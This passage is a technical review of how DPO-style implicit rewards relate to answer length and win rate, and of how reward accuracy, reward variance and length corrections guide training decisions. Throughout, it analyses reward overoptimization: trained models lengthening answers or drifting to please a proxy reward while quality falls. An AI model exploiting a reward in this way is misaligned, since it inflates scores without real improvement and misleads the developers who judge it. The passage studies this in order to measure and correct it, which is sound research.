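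This is good evidence that the summed reward can do damage when the chosen responses are short, but weaker evidence that the formula alone causes the damage. In the "shorter" subset, always picking the shorter response ranks every training pair correctly, so DPO may have learned brevity from the data. SamPO would help in that case too, because its margin can't grow just from summing over more rejected tokens. To isolate the formula's effect, one could train on pairs of unequal length in which the chosen response is longer exactly half the time.

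The answer lengths of the trained models also give mixed evidence. On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers from 262 to 372 tokens, while SamPO lengthened them to 339, removing about 30% of the increase. A version that averaged the log-ratios and rescaled them to the pair's mean length removed about 80%, but had a lower length-controlled win rate (14.5% against SamPO's 17.6%). Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers averaged 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after, so there was almost no increase to remove. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier preference training had made its answer length stable.

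They also trained Pythia 2.8B, the model that Park and colleagues had used. SamPO's answers were less than half as long as DPO's on HH (113 tokens against 250), but longer on TL;DR (70 against 54). Their reimplementation of the length penalty hardly changed the length on HH (246 tokens). The paper lists the same length, to two decimal places, for another method, so that figure may be a misprint.

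### When the reward labels its own training data

A reward's behaviour on policy samples matters most when developers use the reward to label those samples. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with Zephyr 7B, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, labelled the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

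The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters (roughly 250 tokens of English) longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, the length differences were almost evenly distributed around zero, so the original labels gave no indication of how strongly the model's own labels would favour length.

Part of the gap arises because the training data uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, which turns a modest correlation between length and reward into a large difference in length. Suppose length and reward are normally distributed and have a within-prompt correlation of 0.3. In a random pair, the higher-scoring response is longer by about a third of a standard deviation on average, while the best of 16 is longer than the worst by more than one standard deviation.

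To correct this, Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted a length term before ranking the responses:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y;\alpha)=\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\alpha\lvert y\rvert.$$

Here $\lvert y\rvert$ counts characters, so these values of $\alpha$ aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues, who count tokens. The correction changes the responses' labels but not the DPO loss, so one can try many values of $\alpha$ by relabeling the same samples, without training a model each time. A random search for the value that brought the average length difference closest to zero gave $\alpha = 0.023$, which reduced the difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

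The next table shows the results of one round of training on self-labelled pairs alone. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, which counts length in characters. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% and a raw win rate of 10.7%.

| $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
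| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Without the correction, the raw win rate rose by 4.7 points but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.6, so most of the raw gain was associated with longer answers. Doubling the correction made the answers much shorter and pushed the raw win rate below its starting point. The correction strength found by the search performed best of the three. Aiming for an average difference of zero is only a rule of thumb, since the average can be zero even when the reward is higher for long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

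Chen, Liu and colleagues defend using the implicit reward to label the model's own text. On 500 pairs of self-generated responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found that an explicit reward produced better labels for a second round of training.

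However, the comparison probably favors the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from the dataset built by selecting the responses that the implicit reward scored highest and lowest after the length correction. The implicit reward therefore tends to score the two responses in a pair far apart, while the explicit model may have scored many of them nearly equal. Random pairs of samples would give a fairer test.

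### Which responses should the correlation cover?

A report of a length correlation should describe the responses used, including who wrote them, the sampling temperature and length cap, the spread of lengths, and whether responses were compared within prompts. It should also give the slope, because a wider spread of lengths can raise $R^2$ without changing the slope. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction for length bias on the optimized policy's own responses, and prove that scores on a fixed dataset can't show whether such a correction succeeded.

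Scoring samples from both the policy and the reference model would help separate accumulation from a real preference for length. In the two-word example, the log-ratio changes by +0.0201 nats per token on the policy's text and −0.0204 on the reference model's, so the two slopes nearly cancel when averaged. If the reward also rose by 0.01 nats for every token, whatever the token, both slopes and their average would rise by 0.01. The cancellation becomes less exact as training moves the policy further from the reference model.

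For someone about to label new data, the relevant responses are the ones awaiting labels. Once their rewards are available, it takes a few minutes to compute the average length difference between the responses that would be chosen and those that would be rejected. In the Zephyr experiment, this difference revealed the problem before any further training.

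## Do better scores on these diagnostics mean a better model?

Most people who train with DPO want a model that writes better answers, but a rise in reward accuracy may not mean that the answers have improved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) compared reward accuracy with win rate across many checkpoints and found almost no relation.

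They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related objectives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same reward margin $m$ between the chosen and rejected responses: $-\log\sigma(m)$ for DPO, $(m-1)^2$ for IPO and $\max(0, 1-m)$ for SLiC. Three model sizes, three objectives and seven values of $\beta$ gave 63 combinations, each trained for one epoch. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

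For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among models of the same size, accuracy and win rate had no discernible relation. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

This null result does not rule out a relation between accuracy and win rate. With 256 pairs, an accuracy near 65% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which could hide a modest relation if checkpoints of the same model size differ in accuracy by only a few points. The relation may also be nonlinear. In the same experiments, win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and the runs with the loosest constraint peaked after a quarter of the data. If accuracy kept rising throughout, a plot that mixed early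 and late checkpoints would show no trend even though accuracy and win rate had risen together at first.

### Accuracy and win rate can part during training

Chen and colleagues found this pattern with likelihood ranking accuracy, which measures how often the policy itself gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and compared its checkpoints over one epoch, using a GPT-4 judge to measure win rate on 500 responses to training prompts. Accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The test loss was still falling when win rate began to drop, so stopping at the lowest test loss would have missed the checkpoint with the highest win rate.

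In another experiment, they changed how strongly the reference model affects training. They multiplied the reference model's log-probability gap by a factor $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - k\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\big].$$

Ordinary DPO has $k = 1$. At $k = 0$ the reference model drops out, and any pair with a loss below 0.693 has a correct likelihood ranking. In models trained with nine values of $k$ from 0 to 2, accuracy and win rate again rose together near the starting weights and moved in opposite directions further away. The two agreed better at higher values of $k$.

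Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the reward margin too far damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The experiments also used only one model size, and a win rate from 500 responses has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Win rate can fall as reward accuracy rises even without DPO's mismatch between its reward and the policy's likelihood. SimPO has no such mismatch. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with different values of SimPO's target margin $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ increased, reward accuracy on held-out pairs rose, while the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

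The loss formula helps explain why, because it gives a pair with reward margin $m$ a gradient weight of $\sigma(\gamma - m)$. If the chosen response already leads by 1, the weight is 0.27 when $\gamma = 0$ and 0.65 when $\gamma = 1.6$. A higher target margin $\gamma$ therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The resulting updates can't improve accuracy on those pairs, but they do change what the model writes. Meng and colleagues found that a higher $\gamma$ lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses, and report that this helped at first but could eventually make the model degenerate.

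### Equal accuracy, different policies

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the optimal policy also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a prompt has a good, a fair and a bad response, with quality scores of 10, 6 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for an average quality of 2.8. The table shows the optimal policy for three reward functions with $\beta = 1$.

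| Reward for good, fair, bad | Pairs ranked correctly | Optimal policy's probabilities | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 100% | 0.42, 0.46, 0.12 | 6.9 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 100% | 0.12, 0.31, 0.57 | 3.0 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 67% | 0.10, 0.82, 0.08 | 5.9 |

The rewards in the top two rows have perfect accuracy, but one produces a much better policy than the other. The reward in the bottom row puts the good and fair responses in the wrong order, yet it produces a better policy than the middle one because it scores both far above the bad response.

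Each reward in the table is also the implicit reward of the policy beside it, up to a constant. A DPO model can therefore have perfect reward accuracy even when it has barely moved from the reference model, as in the middle row. Keeping that reward and lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise the average quality to 5.7, but you can't tell from the accuracy that $\beta$ needs lowering.

Accuracy also ignores all responses outside the test pairs. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.4 to the chosen response, 0.4 to the rejected one, and 0.2 to a third response that appears in no pair. One trained policy changes these to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another to 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. The chosen response is three times as probable as the rejected one under both, so the two policies have the same DPO loss and the same reward accuracy. But the second policy nearly always writes the third response,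 which no annotator has judged.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that when the data contain conflicting preferences, infinitely many policies can minimize such a loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. They also demonstrate the shift in a toy model that picks one of three actions at each step. They first trained it to imitate three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, some paths outside the data gained substantial probability, while the paths in the preference pair often lost it. DPO's results varied considerably between repeated runs. They used a single pair to exaggerate the shortage of data, so the experiment shows that the shift can happen but not how large it is in a real language model.

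Some loss of probability on the preferred responses may be necessary. In the summarization experiments, win rates first rose as the average implicit reward of the preferred responses fell, and declined only after that reward had fallen further. So a drop in the preferred responses' log-probability does not by itself mean the model is worse.

### What explicit reward models show

With an explicit reward model, researchers can measure accuracy, train a policy on the reward, and see how good the policy becomes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of prompts whose responses came from Pythia 2.8B, the policy to be trained, rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward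 ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but with smaller differences in reward between responses.

| Reward | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy samples | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% policy samples | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% policy samples | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% policy samples | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
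| 0% policy samples | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Among the five trained models, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses, so choosing by UltraFeedback accuracy would have meant picking the least accurate one for scoring that policy.

Reward variance, computed here after putting all rewards on a common scale, measures how widely a reward spreads the scores of the policy's responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average, so it changes the policy slowly if all likely responses score nearly the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. They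 also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy while an almost entirely inaccurate one improves it quickly.

Consistent with the theory, the squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one epoch, the policy's gain in ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. But these correlations come from six rewards, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and Razin and colleagues warn that the relation depends on which reward models are compared. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because less accurate rewards are easier to exploit.

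Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, seem to contradict this, since they found that accuracy best predicted how well the finished model performed. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine datasets with DPO, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. Of the measures they tried, the reward model's accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes correlated best with the resulting scores, at about 0.77.

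The two results are compatible because the training methods use the reward differently. Reinforcement learning uses the size of each reward, so low variance slows it down. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the reward only decided which response to label as chosen and which as rejected, so moving the rewards closer together without changing their order would not have changed the labels. Razin and colleagues similarly note that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and returns the highest-scoring one.

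The 0.77 correlation is uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.95. It was also the strongest correlation among dozens of combinations of measure and subject. Both the test pairs and the final scores came from Chatbot Arena users, so a shared taste for a certain style could strengthen the correlation. The correlation did weaken slightly when the scores were adjusted for style.

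*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, includes a table of reward models' accuracies on difficult prompts. The correlation between these accuracies and the final scores, calculated from the published figures, is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the top two reward models, which come from the same family. The table also lists NaiveVerbosityModel, apparently a length-only baseline, with an accuracy of 59.8%. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was slightly less accurate, at 59.1%, but the copy of Llama trained on its labels scored 1200 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 1178 for the original. OffsetBias also averaged 64% accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, compared with 46% for the length baseline. So a reward model can be no more accurate than a length baseline on one set of human preferences and still produce useful labels.

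RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so this suggests that small differences near the top are a poor basis for choosing between models. The benchmark may still separate good reward models from bad ones.

### Does the length correlation predict output length?

The implicit reward determines exactly how much longer a model's answers to a prompt become. Since $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta} = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and this ratio averages 1 over the reference model's responses,

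$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\lvert y\rvert - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\lvert y\rvert = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\lvert y\rvert,\; e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}\big).$$

This is a covariance, so it depends on the size of the reward differences, which a rank correlation ignores. Suppose the reference model writes a 100-token answer half the time and a 200-token answer the other half. Average length rises by 1 token if training raises the longer answer's probability to 0.51, and by 40 tokens if training raises it to 0.9. The rank correlation between length and reward is +1 in both cases.

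Results from summarization are another reason not to use the correlation to predict answer length. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on length in the models' own summaries. Length explained more of the variance in reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when the policy stayed closer to the reference model. But Park and colleagues, also using Pythia and Reddit summaries, found that answers were longer when a smaller $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference model. Together, these results suggest that as $\beta$ falls, length explains less of the reward while the answers get longer. They come from separate runs, so a firmer test would measure both quantities on the same checkpoints.

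SimPO likewise doubled the length of Mistral's answers but barely changed the correlation between likelihood and length. Sampling answers and counting their tokens is a better way to tell whether a model has become wordier.

Weakening the dependence on length doesn't guarantee a better model either. Rafailov and colleagues added Park and colleagues' length penalty to DPO when training Pythia 2.8B. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model, but win rate still fell when the policy moved too far. At some distances, the penalized model did worse than the one trained with ordinary DPO.

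### Which decisions can the diagnostics inform?

For choosing a checkpoint, reward accuracy is mainly useful for detecting a failed run. Accuracy that stays near 50% on the training pairs means the model is not learning the preferences, and accuracy far below 50% may mean the chosen and rejected labels are swapped. Among checkpoints that pass this check, higher accuracy is not a good reason to prefer one. A better way to choose is to save several checkpoints from the first quarter of the epoch onwards, sample each one's answers to the same prompts, and compare their length-controlled win rates.

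Both diagnostics are more useful when the reward will label new data, because the labels depend directly on how the reward ranks responses. Measuring accuracy on the responses awaiting labels requires independent judgements of a few hundred pairs, preferably from people. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores on its weaker subjects predicted the finished model's performance better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This is another reason to score each subject separately.

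Comparing training objectives is harder because one objective's reward can fit the preferences better, as measured by held-out accuracy, while the model's answers are worse, as SimPO's margin sweep shows. It would be fairer to tune each objective separately and plot win rate against KL divergence from the reference model, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Length correlations can then help explain a difference in win rate, if they are computed from the same form of score and the same responses for every model.
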